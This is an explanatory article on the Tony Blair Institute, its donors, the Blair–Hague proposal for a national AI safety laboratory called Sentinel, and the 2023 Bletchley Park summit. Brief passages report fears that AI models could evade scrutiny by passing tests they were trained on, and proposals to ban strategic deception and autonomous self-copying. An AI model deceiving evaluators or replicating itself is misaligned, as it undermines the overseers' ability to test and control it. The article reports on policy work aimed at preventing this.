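# The Tony Blair Institute, the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and the UK AI Safety Institute

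## What is the Tony Blair Institute, and how did it come to be involved in UK AI policy in 2023?

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit organisation in London that advises governments and publishes policy proposals. Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007, founded it in 2016 and is its executive chairman. In June 2023 TBI published a report by Blair and William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party, on how Britain should respond to artificial intelligence. Among other things, they recommended a national laboratory to test and control advanced AI, provisionally called Sentinel. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test advanced AI models.

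### The institute and its donors

Blair registered TBI as a company on 1 December 2016. At the time, the Tony Blair Institute (2016) gave its aim as making globalisation work for all by helping governments to reduce poverty, foster religious tolerance and advance peace. AI was not part of this founding purpose. Blair put in about £8 million from the reserves of his earlier company, Windrush Ventures. He takes no salary. As TBI's sole member, he controls the organisation.

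Most of TBI's staff advise presidents, prime ministers and ministries, often in teams that sit inside the government concerned. The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2022* (2023) lists examples of this work, including a national health security policy for Ghana and an overhaul of passport services in Kenya. A smaller policy unit produces research and proposals. In June 2022 it started Future of Britain, a programme on British affairs under which both Blair–Hague reports of 2023 appeared. TBI was growing fast at the time. In 2023 it had projects in 36 countries and a turnover of $145.3 million, and by December it had 874 employees, according to its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024). Turnover rose to $161.3 million in 2024, according to its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December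 2024* (2025).

Much of the money behind this growth came from Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, a US software and cloud company that sells heavily to governments, including Britain's. *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, an investigation by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin that also ran in the New Statesman in September 2025, found that the Larry Ellison Foundation had given or pledged at least £257 million to TBI since 2021. For comparison, the journalists put the 2023–24 incomes of two well-known British think tanks, Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, at £4.3 million.

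The journalists interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymously. Several said TBI had come to promote technology in general and Oracle in particular. They recalled joint retreats with Oracle, held earlier at Ellison's properties in the United States and by 2023 at TBI's London headquarters. Two said that colleagues had begun to remove sections on risk from their draft reports. One former senior adviser called Oracle and TBI inseparable on technology policy. TBI replied that the two are separate entities, that it does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests or any other provider's, and that governments alone choose their suppliers. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, denied any conflict of interest and said that TBI ringfences donations. The journalists did not suggest that anyone had broken the law.

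Anonymous testimony from unhappy former employees has limits, but 29 interviews is a good number, and TBI's own accounts confirm the turn towards technology. It offered technology-related support to 20 per cent of its client countries in 2020 and 84 per cent in 2022, a rise it attributes to demand from governments. It is less clear how far any of this bears on AI safety. The cases that Geoghegan and colleagues document concern health records, a proposed national data library and software for governments abroad, not Sentinel. If Ellison's money is a reason to read the Blair–Hague reports warily, it applies most directly to their recommendations on public data, where Oracle could win contracts.

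TBI has also received smaller sums of technology money. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2025), lists $350,000 for work with the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute. TBI also runs a paid network for companies. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, reported from internal documents that membership starts at $25,000 a year and that members include Microsoft, Amazon and Uber. The phrase in their title comes from Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, who objected to TBI's offer of networking around party conferences. TBI denied any impropriety, compared the network to ordinary event sponsorship, and said that it does not lobby for members. Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony’s minor tantrum*, recounts that TBI responded to further questions by accusing the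 reporters of a partisan agenda and declining to engage further.

### Blair, Hague and the "strategic state"

Hague had led the Conservative opposition against Blair in the House of Commons, and the pairing of their names was meant to attract attention. In the newsletter post *A New National Purpose*, Phillips, a member of the team behind their first report, compared it for foreign readers to Barack Obama and Mitt Romney issuing a joint programme. Hague and Blair gave their own reasons in *Science Is the Single Issue All Our Dreams Depend On*, published in The Times on 22 February 2023. They argued that a technological revolution as large as the Industrial Revolution had begun while British politicians were still quarrelling over small changes to tax and spending. They said no party could reach its goals, whether a growing economy or a more equal society, unless the country led in science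 and technology. Because the work would outlast any one government, both main parties had to commit to it.

In the report they published that day, *A New National Purpose: Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*, Blair and Hague (2023) called for a "strategic state", a government that does fewer things but does them better, with technology at the core of public services and the prime minister's authority behind the change. The report proposed a digital identity for every citizen, linked health data, more public research funding and state-developed AI systems. It singled out AI, biotechnology and climate technology. Blair and Hague worried that Britain held only 1.3 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 supercomputers, and that so much AI talent was concentrated in a few companies that the state lacked the expertise to oversee AI democratically.

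Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state* highlighted their criticism of the Treasury, the finance ministry, for making policy "by accountant". Blair and Hague wanted expert judgement to guide science spending instead. They also wanted a new kind of minister, recruited from outside politics, to run programmes the way the Vaccine Taskforce had run the purchase of Covid-19 vaccines. Four months later they applied many of these ideas to AI.

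### The taskforce and the June 2023 report

By then the government had also acted, publishing a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans) on AI regulation in March 2023. Ministers later summarised it in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) as containing five principles and a promise of ways to monitor AI risks and adapt the rules as the technology changed. The same month the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, which are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many different tasks after being trained on huge amounts of data.

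On 24 April the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave the Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million. The government's press release that day, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, mentions safety throughout, but its practical plans lean towards using the technology. The taskforce was to spend on infrastructure and procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce and said it would report directly to the prime minister and technology secretary.

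On 13 June, TBI published the second Blair–Hague report, *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain* (Blair and Hague, 2023), which welcomed the taskforce and asked for a stronger one. Blair and Hague thought the comparison with vaccines was misleading in one respect, because the Vaccine Taskforce knew from its first day that it had to buy vaccines as quickly as possible, whereas nobody could yet define the equivalent task for AI. Fixing a mission too early, they argued, would lock in the assumptions of the moment. They therefore proposed two phases. The taskforce would first look for areas where it could add most, and would be free to invest while it looked. It would then put a choice of focus areas to the prime minister for approval and pursue them as a mission, keeping back part of its budget to continue searching. Throughout both phases, it would aim to bring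 about safe and democratic AI and to get the technology into use for the public good.

Blair and Hague's other requests followed from the February argument about the state. They wanted the head of the taskforce to report directly to the prime minister. They wanted the taskforce to choose its own staff and have legal freedoms like those of the Vaccine Taskforce, by legislation if necessary. They also wanted it to be independent of the Treasury's usual method of approving spending, in which a department submits a business case with the expected costs and benefits. They objected that such a case requires knowing in advance what the research will discover. They considered £100 million too little, at less than a tenth of the annual budget of Google DeepMind, the London-based AI company, and called for an urgent review of the sum without proposing a figure.

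One of these requests differed little from what ministers had promised in April, when they said the taskforce would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The only difference was that the request left out the technology secretary. The requests about money and the Treasury went much further than anything the government had offered.

Blair and Hague treated the taskforce and Sentinel as separate bodies. In their chapter on how the government should organise itself, they described the taskforce as a fast-moving unit near the prime minister that would fund and buy things. In the next chapter, they described Sentinel as a permanent research laboratory, which they wanted to launch with money taken from the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The government did not keep to this separation, and AISI grew out of the taskforce.

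### From June to the summit

Sunak announced in June that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. On 18 June, five days after the Blair–Hague report, the government named Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. His appointment may not have been a response to TBI's advice, because the government had said in April that it would name a chair during the summer, and the taskforce still reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The emphasis had changed since April, however. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research ahead of the summit as a key focus for the coming months, and said that AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

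Ministers had noticed the report. Soon after Hogarth's appointment, the foreign-policy institute Chatham House held an event on AI governance in partnership with TBI and Microsoft. Blair and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, were on the panel, and Chloe Smith, by then the technology secretary, sent a video. In Chatham House's transcript, *Global AI Governance*, she calls the Blair–Hague report "compelling" for the way it sets out the promise of AI and the need for Britain to stay at the forefront. She did not mention Sentinel or endorse any particular recommendation. Speaking after the video, Blair repeated the report's proposal that the taskforce should report to the prime minister, arguing that change of this kind had to come from the centre of government.

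Not all of the press coverage was favourable. In *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*, an interview for the technology news site Sifted, Tim Smith (2023) pressed Blair on how some of the ideas would work. For example, he asked how AI could tutor children when chatbots invent facts, and how compulsory labels on deepfakes would work when anyone can edit them out. Blair said more than once that he was not sure, and that policymakers needed to work it out with the people building the technology.

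On 7 September the government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. It used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, a much narrower category than "foundation models", which includes older and weaker systems. Ministers told Parliament in a policy update on 19 September that the new name recognised the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. The unit was still far from the independence that Blair and Hague had wanted. According to the same statement, a senior official in the technology department oversaw its civil servants and answered to the department's permanent secretary, who as accounting officer was responsible for the money.

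Sunak made the public case for the summit in a speech on 26 October, and delegations met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. A week later, ministers reported in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that 28 governments had backed a declaration and that the UK had launched AISI, which they described as the world's first institute of its kind.

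## What was Sentinel, the national AI safety laboratory that the institute proposed?

Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel, their proposed national laboratory, to work with AI companies and to admit other countries as members. They hoped that within five years it would provide the basis for international regulation of AI.

### The case for a state laboratory

Blair and Hague accepted that many leading AI companies had behaved responsibly so far, but they gave three reasons not to rely on this. Companies compete with one another, so safety is not their priority. A company that controlled advanced AI could become more powerful than any private organisation in history, and possibly more powerful than the state. A government cannot regulate something it does not understand and cannot predict, and Blair and Hague thought the British government was in that position with AI.

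As evidence of official ignorance, the institute said that the government's advisers had overlooked the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, until ChatGPT made headlines. It put public spending on AI at £200 million to £300 million a year, just over 1 per cent of the research budget. It estimated that, under existing plans, the British state would have about as much computing power in 2026 as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022, and would have to spread it across many other uses. The government planned to provide 3,000 specialised AI chips for public research, a tenth of the number OpenAI had used to train one model, and the institute called for 30,000.

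Only the point about ignorance directly supports building a laboratory. Worries about competition and corporate power are also reasons for safety laws or competition policy, which don't require a government to do its own AI research. Blair and Hague thought a state with its own AI capability could balance the power of the companies. A laboratory that mostly tested other people's models would give the state knowledge, but not much power unless the law also let it act on the findings.

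### What Sentinel would do

Sentinel's first objective was to develop and use methods for examining advanced AI systems, focusing on the most capable models of the day. This work included evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves, and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Sentinel would also look for ways to control and contain dangerous systems, and work out how to regulate them as the research progressed.

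Some evaluations already existed in 2023, but nobody knew whether they were the right ones. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to find out, to invent better ones and to keep some of them private. Companies train models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a published test can end up in a later model's training data. That model may then pass because it was trained on the questions, and Blair and Hague feared that models could evade scrutiny in this way. However, outside researchers cannot check a private test. Blair and Hague left it to Sentinel to decide which tests to publish.

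The second objective was to keep the UK and its partners' understanding of AI close to the frontier, and to give them advice they could trust. For example, Sentinel might judge whether superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) was likely within two years, and "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities". Blair and Hague did not explain who would decide on a slowdown or what would happen to a company that refused. They said Sentinel should not advance the frontier itself unless safety also improved.

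Sentinel would also support research into different kinds of AI. Blair and Hague worried that companies were focusing too much on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, because these were the easiest to sell. They wanted the state to look for algorithms that people could interpret and control more easily, and that might match the abilities of language models if built at the same scale. Britain's research institutions had neglected neural networks until about a decade earlier, and Blair and Hague did not want the state to miss the next unfashionable idea. This objective is hard to reconcile with the limit on advancing the frontier, because a safer algorithm that was just as capable would be commercially valuable, and companies might use it to develop AI faster.

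The institute wanted to staff Sentinel much as governments had staffed security work in the 1940s, when they recruited leading mathematicians and physicists. It also wanted lawyers, economists and philosophers, because it doubted that the solutions would be purely technical. The institute expected that by buying audits and tests through Sentinel, the government could help start a British industry in checking AI systems for customers.

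### The four conditions

Blair and Hague set four conditions, which they called red lines, and warned that Sentinel would probably fail if the government breached them.

The first was enough money to do cutting-edge work, with the freedom to make agreements with companies quickly. They gave no budget for Sentinel, but for comparison cited DeepMind, which had spent roughly £1 billion a year before its merger with Google, mostly on salaries and computing. They thought it better to fund nothing than a laboratory too small to matter globally.

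This yardstick fits poorly with another of their examples, Mila, a publicly funded AI institute in Montreal led by the neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They cited it as proof that a public laboratory could do first-rate work. One of the report's authors had helped to rank Mila 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers, despite its relatively small budget, so good research can cost much less than £1 billion a year. Building new kinds of AI at the scale of the companies' own models might not cost less, since by Blair and Hague's account a single training run at OpenAI already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing existing models would be far cheaper. The money Sentinel needed therefore depended on which of its objectives came first, and Blair and Hague did not rank them.

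The second condition was the kind of freedom given to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a new public body that funds high-risk research. James Phillips, who helped to set up ARIA as a government adviser and later co-wrote the June report, described these freedoms in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, an interview given after the 2024 election. Most public bodies have a business case that sets out in minute detail, years ahead, what they will do, but ARIA's is essentially empty. The government appoints a board, which is mainly responsible for the money, and the agency's leaders choose its programmes, staff and procedures. As a safeguard, the law allows a minister to close ARIA after ten years without new legislation. Phillips's model was the American agency ARPA, where, he said, two officials agreed in a 20-minute conversation to spend about $1 million on the forerunner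 of the internet.

The third condition was that a technical expert, such as the head of a leading AI company's laboratory, should run Sentinel, with legislation if necessary to keep bureaucracy out of the way. Such a director would understand the models, but would also have friends, habits and perhaps shares from the industry that Sentinel was to examine. Blair and Hague recognised this risk elsewhere in the report, where they proposed year-long exchanges of staff between government and AI companies. They wanted a code of conduct for these exchanges, which they insisted must not be onerous, to stop the companies from gaining too much influence over their overseers, but they proposed no such code for Sentinel's director.

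The fourth was strong information security. Sentinel would hold models that hostile states or criminals might want to steal, and it would need to contain any system that proved dangerous in testing. Companies would also have little reason to hand over their most valuable property to a laboratory that could not protect it.

### Access to companies' models

Sentinel could do little without access to AI models, and in 2023 no British law required companies to provide it. Blair and Hague suggested that companies start by pledging to give Sentinel the code and other details of their models. In return, the government might let them train new models on public data. If enough countries supported the approach, the pledges could become legal requirements.

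The institute suggested two possible requirements for AI companies. International legislation could make membership of Sentinel compulsory for those above a certain size. Participating countries could also require companies to have Sentinel evaluate any model above a certain level of capability before supplying it to their governments. A company could skip these evaluations and still sell the model to other customers, so the second requirement would work only if government contracts mattered enough to the company.

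Blair and Hague also recommended that companies report training runs that used at least as much computing power as GPT-4, though they left open whether the government should require this or only encourage it. Officials could have learned from such reports about a powerful model while its developer was still building it, whereas the proposed rule on government purchases would apply only once the model was ready for sale.

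### "Regulation is research"

Blair and Hague argued that regulating AI requires continuing research, a view they summarised as "regulation is research; research is regulation". They said that nobody has a theory of AI models comparable to the settled physics that a bridge inspector relies on, and that researchers keep discovering new abilities in existing models. A regulator must therefore find out by experiment what the models can do before writing a sensible rule, and the next experiment may show that the rule is wrong.

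The institute compared Sentinel loosely to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory where countries share facilities that none would build alone. It hoped Sentinel would become the "brain" of an international regulator resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. Sentinel would begin by promoting good practice at the top AI companies. Within five years, it was meant to form "the international regulatory function across the AI ecosystem", in time for the spread of very capable models.

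Blair and Hague wanted Britain to launch Sentinel at once and invite others to join, rather than wait for an agreement. They promised members better terms than the European Union had offered in its Horizon Europe research programme. Britain would charge no premium for membership and would not use it as leverage in other negotiations. They thought Britain was the natural host because DeepMind had drawn so much talent to London. They expected the United States to hesitate to do such research in the public sector, and thought the EU had too few researchers working at the frontier.

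The two models, CERN and the IAEA, do very different jobs. CERN does research and has no regulatory role. The IAEA has its own laboratories, but its authority to inspect comes from agreements that governments have signed. Britain could copy CERN's research role by itself, at least on a small scale, but it could not give itself the IAEA's powers over companies in California or Beijing.

The argument from expertise also has a gap. Even if nobody can regulate AI without doing research on it, regulators could work closely with researchers from a separate organisation. Blair and Hague seem to have been undecided about whether to combine the two roles. For Britain, they wanted Sentinel to advise on regulation and recommended a separate regulator "in tandem with Sentinel" in the medium term, but they expected Sentinel itself to grow into the regulator internationally.

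Combining research and regulation in one body has some advantages. Very few people understand the most advanced models, and a regulator that had to compete with Sentinel for staff might be unable to follow its findings. Results would also reach the people writing the rules sooner. But a laboratory that depends on companies' goodwill for access has a reason to go easy on them, which a regulator should not have. Sentinel would also be developing alternatives to the models it was judging. ARIA's freedoms would also suit a regulator poorly. A funding agency can reasonably back a risky project after a short conversation, because the worst likely result is wasted money, but a company barred from selling its product will expect published rules, reasons and a right of appeal. Blair and Hague made a good case for a regulator with guaranteed access to Sentinel's staff and results, but they gave no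 argument that would justify a merger.

### Where the idea came from

The title page of the Blair and Hague report lists four authors: Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth. The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI* identifies Macon-Cooney as the lead author and reports that he spoke at the launch mainly about growth and a new generation of "superstar companies". Phillips's other writing and interviews are much closer to the thinking behind Sentinel.

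Phillips, a neuroscientist, joined Downing Street in April 2020 as a science adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. He told Statecraft that his team spent months trying to persuade officials to use fast, cheap Covid tests alongside slower, more accurate ones. He said the people in charge lacked the scientific knowledge to judge the argument and deferred to official advice. He concluded that a government trying something outside the consensus should hire a new team. The plan for Sentinel follows the same reasoning, with an expert leader, freedom from normal rules and new staff. But the interview took place about a year after the report, so Phillips may have had Sentinel in mind when he described his experience.

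Before the June report, Phillips had also studied British science with Paul Nightingale of the University of Sussex. Politicians like to quote the fact that Britain produces 13 per cent of the world's most-cited 1 per cent of papers. Times Higher Education's *UK science ‘smashed’ by US and China in priority areas* reported that when Phillips and Nightingale looked at a far smaller group of top papers, they found Britain level with countries such as Switzerland and Denmark. Verdict's *UK’s over-dependence on Google’s DeepMind harms its global AI competitiveness* reported that Britain's share of citations among the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.84 per cent to 1.86 per cent without DeepMind. Phillips and Nightingale thought that breakthroughs depended on a few unusual organisations, such as DeepMind and Cambridge's Laboratory of Molecular Biology. Phillips later called the analysis far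 from definitive, and one laboratory's work can greatly change a count of only 100 papers. Blair and Hague nevertheless cited the study when they warned that Britain depended too heavily on DeepMind.

In *Mind games*, a Spectator article published days before the Bletchley summit, Phillips (2023) traced the concern about superintelligence back to Downing Street as well. He recalled AI researchers telling his team that they were much closer to superintelligence than the public knew, and that some of them were frightened. He wanted an independent body to assess the next generation of models before release, because companies preferred to test their own models or choose their own testers. But he also argued that testing, which was to be Sentinel's main work, does nothing to slow the race between companies, because it comes after a model has been built. He suggested that the government could also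 promote limits on the computing power used in training, and raised the idea of an international laboratory that would control the development of AI.

### The dispute with the Alan Turing Institute

Blair and Hague wanted to redirect the Alan Turing Institute's AI money to Sentinel. More than a dozen universities backed the Turing, which also received funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder. They wrote that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI, and wanted it to concentrate instead on digital twins, which are computer models of real objects or systems. They thought reform would not be enough because modern AI required too many changes of staff.

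Their main evidence was that the Turing's latest AI strategy hardly mentioned large language models or artificial general intelligence, and that groups with modest budgets, such as Mila and the open-source collective EleutherAI, had achieved a lot. They also cited earlier criticism from the Royal Statistical Society's data science and AI section. Martin Goodson, then of the society, called the Turing "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK", a remark quoted in the essay *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025).

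Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, told Times Higher Education that TBI had not sought a wide range of opinions and that its comments on the Turing were "ill-informed". He pointed to the Turing's work with industry, the public sector and charities, and said its experts from across the country made it uniquely suited to advise the government. He wanted ministers to invest more in AI research.

Smith had a point about consultation. Blair and Hague thanked 18 people, including three from DeepMind and several academics and policy researchers, but listed nobody as belonging to the Turing. His reply to their main complaint was weaker. They said the Turing had fallen behind in the research that produced ChatGPT, and he defended it as an adviser and a partner in applied projects. But Blair and Hague made the same complaint about the AI strategies of Cambridge University and the government. If so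 many institutions missed the rise of language models, a replacement for the Turing might miss the next change too.

Some of the technology industry took TBI's side. Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, written by an investor who spoke at the report's launch, welcomed the criticism of the Turing. Blair and Hague had thanked Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital for his help, but the investor disagreed with them about risk. He said nobody had shown how existing AI could lead to a system that destroyed the world, and suspected that large companies favoured licences for AI models because these would hurt open-source competitors. He preferred to let existing regulators deal with specific harms. His doubts about extinction did not remove the need for government experts who could test models, because Blair and Hague also listed other dangers, such as the use of AI to design nerve agents.

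Later reviews partly supported both sides. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), which an independent panel carried out in 2023, found clear value in the Turing's work and called for a stronger funding settlement. But it criticised how the institute was run, as Times Higher Education reported in *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

The Alan Turing Institute survived, but ministers pushed it towards defence. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says think tank* (2025) quotes a letter from Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, asking the institute to make defence and national security a core part of its work. By mid-September the institute's chief executive had resigned and Kyle had lost his post in a reshuffle, but the institute still looked set to continue with the plan, according to Times Higher Education's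 *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). In 2026 the national funding body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), published a further assessment, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, which recognised scientific excellence but called for a clearer focus and stronger governance. UKRI judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKTN's April report, *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026).

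## What did Blair and his institute want from the summit, and how much of it happened?

On 28 June 2023, at the event Chatham House held with TBI and Microsoft, Blair set out modest hopes for the summit, although he expected AI to transform almost everything governments do. Ebrahimi (2023), in *Governments and businesses must get to grips with AI, Tony Blair warns*, reported that Blair again urged politicians to make AI their mission.

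### Blair's remarks on the summit

Brad Smith of Microsoft told the audience that the world needed "a new paradigm" for managing AI safety, and that Britain could help by sponsoring a summit. Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked what the new paradigm would be. Smith suggested learning from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that helps countries keep to common safety standards for aircraft. According to Chatham House's transcript, Blair thought "we'll be lucky to get a new paradigm" by the end of the year. He hoped the summit would instead bring "an exposing of the political class to the full magnitude of this challenge", which he said would be a good first step.

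Blair mentioned the risks of bioweapons, election interference and heavy job losses among office workers, but he called himself "an opportunity person". He complained that politicians turn to regulation because they understand it, and find it much harder to imagine how public services could change. A summit about the risks of advanced AI could teach them only part of what he wanted them to learn.

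Bronwen Maddox, the director of Chatham House, also asked the panel for their instincts on whether there should be a new agency to regulate AI, mentioning the IAEA as a model that some people favoured. Martha Lane Fox, the president of the British Chambers of Commerce, said yes, though perhaps only for five years. Blair agreed, "subject to getting really good people to run them". It is unclear whether he meant a British agency, an international one or both, and he did not suggest that the summit should create it.

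### The proposals in the June report

The Blair–Hague report was much more ambitious, but its diplomatic proposals were advice on British policy in general, not an agenda for the summit. The UK government had announced the summit on 7 June, six days before the report came out. Blair and Hague did not mention the summit in their discussion of international regulation, though they praised the prime minister for starting the conversation with other countries.

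Blair and Hague wanted Britain to start with a set of core principles for developing and governing AI, and to approach every country about them, "regardless of the status of diplomatic relations". The agreement would be loose and not legally binding, so that governments could build on it later. They thought this was realistic because the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO had already published principles with much the same aim of keeping AI systems under human authority.

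Talking to every country meant talking to China. Blair and Hague assumed that no government would want large AI risks that it could not control. They noted that the Chinese Communist Party wanted controllable AI, though sometimes for very different reasons from Britain's. They compared dealing with China on AI to climate change, on which Britain also had to deal with China directly.

They also wanted world leaders to sign a statement on the promise and dangers of AI, in the spirit of the manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955 about nuclear weapons. The comparison is a little awkward because Russell, Einstein and their co-signatories were scientists and intellectuals appealing to governments, so they could be blunt. Leaders have more power to act on a warning, but they have to agree on its wording.

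Blair and Hague wanted the United States and Britain to negotiate an early agreement in which every nuclear power promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States had recently declared that humans should keep this control, and Britain had made a similar commitment.

Blair and Hague also wanted some binding rules alongside these voluntary steps. They wanted Britain, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, to push for a UN framework or treaty on the most urgent safeguards. The negotiations would cover lethal autonomous weapons and the use of AI in research at laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The UN secretary-general already had proposals on AI, but they were part of the Global Digital Compact, a broader plan that also dealt with matters such as internet access. Blair and Hague thought that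 plan was too broad for this purpose.

Finally, they asked the government to discuss which capabilities might need an outright international ban. Their candidates included:

- impersonating a particular person without permission
- strategic deception
- copying itself autonomously, as a computer virus does
- creating biological weapons or deploying nuclear ones

They also suggested that AI agents, which act on their own rather than helping a person to act, might prove too dangerous to develop to a high level. They left the question of how to enforce a ban to the negotiations.

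Blair, Hague and TBI do not appear to have followed this up with requests for the summit itself. The closest was probably Phillips's article in the Spectator a few days beforehand, but he wrote it in his own name. TBI is also missing from *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's list of organisations confirmed to attend, which has 46 entries from academia and civil society, including the Alan Turing Institute.

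### The invitation to China

In July the government had still not said whether it would invite China. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, urged the government to invite China at TBI's Future of Britain conference. The National (2023) quoted him as saying it is "never sensible to exclude the people who are leading in certain areas". Vallance was a guest giving his own opinion, although it matched what Blair and Hague had written in June. Blair's own speech there was mostly about rebuilding the state around technology.

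The government did invite China, over the objections of some Conservatives. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Sunak that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, which quotes her letter, Chinese officials attended on both days, but the hosts left them out of one meeting on safety and security risks. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for countries to share knowledge about AI and make the technology open source.

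Truss's objection would have been serious against a treaty or a ban, because a country that secretly broke the rules could gain an advantage over those that kept them. It matters less for the agreement governments reached at Bletchley Park, which was a statement of principles that required no specific action.

### What the summit produced

On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The participants agreed that the developers of such models have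 a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. They also promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, while accepting that these policies would differ between countries.

The next day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies went further and agreed to cooperate on testing the next generation of models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China took no part. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that someone other than the developer tests advanced models before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing ability and to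 share results where they safely could. Britain launched AISI as its contribution.

The statement sets out plans and responsibilities but creates no legal duty. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) adds that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. A company that changed its mind would have broken only a public promise.

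All the countries present also backed a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, with a panel of government representatives to advise the writers. The UK government's statement *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) explained that Bengio's team would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. This restriction probably made it easier for governments with very different policies to support the report.

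South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to hold the next full one a year later. The participants left several stricter ideas for those meetings. Some had suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, or that governments should test models early in training. Others thought developers might have to prove some models safe before releasing them, and that any AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch.

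### Comparing the proposals with the results

A "not met" in this table means only that governments did not do at Bletchley Park what Blair and Hague had recommended in June. It does not prove that the summit failed, because the two men did not write their proposals for the summit.

| Proposal | What happened at Bletchley Park | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding principles open to all countries | 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration | Partly met |
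| Direct engagement with China | China attended and backed the declaration, but not the testing statement | Met |
| A leaders' statement like the Russell–Einstein Manifesto | Governments warned of catastrophic harm, in cautious language | Partly met |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | No agreement | Not met |
| A UN framework on urgent safeguards | Participants welcomed the UN's existing work | Not met |
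| Discussion of banning some capabilities | Participants discussed limits on releasing models, but recorded no talks on bans | Not met |

The first result could almost count as achieved. The declaration had the loose, unenforceable form that Blair and Hague wanted for a first agreement, and it called for AI that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", much like earlier international principles. But the 28 countries were only about one in seven of the UN's members, and Russia was not among them. An approach to all countries, whatever the state of relations, would have included Russia.

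The declaration is weaker as a successor to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, and it seems unlikely that anyone will quote it in 70 years' time. Its warning about catastrophe is plain enough, and it was remarkable that both the United States and China supported it. The rest is diplomatic prose, in which governments resolve to act "as appropriate" and through existing forums.

The summit could not have settled the nuclear question, because Russia, Pakistan and North Korea were absent. Military uses of AI came up, but the British chair recorded that they were not the main subject on either day.

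The participants also did not begin work on a UN treaty. They said that Bengio's report would inform the UN's advisory body on AI, but otherwise kept the summits separate from the UN. The UN has since moved towards the kind of wide-ranging talks that Blair and Hague thought unsuitable. More than 170 countries met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI governance, where the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke about surveillance, disinformation and the inclusion of developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

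The stricter ideas that participants put off to later summits come closest to the bans Blair and Hague proposed, but they work differently. A rule that developers must prove a model safe applies to the whole model and lets them release it once they have done so. Blair and Hague wanted to ban anyone from building certain abilities, such as self-replication, at all.

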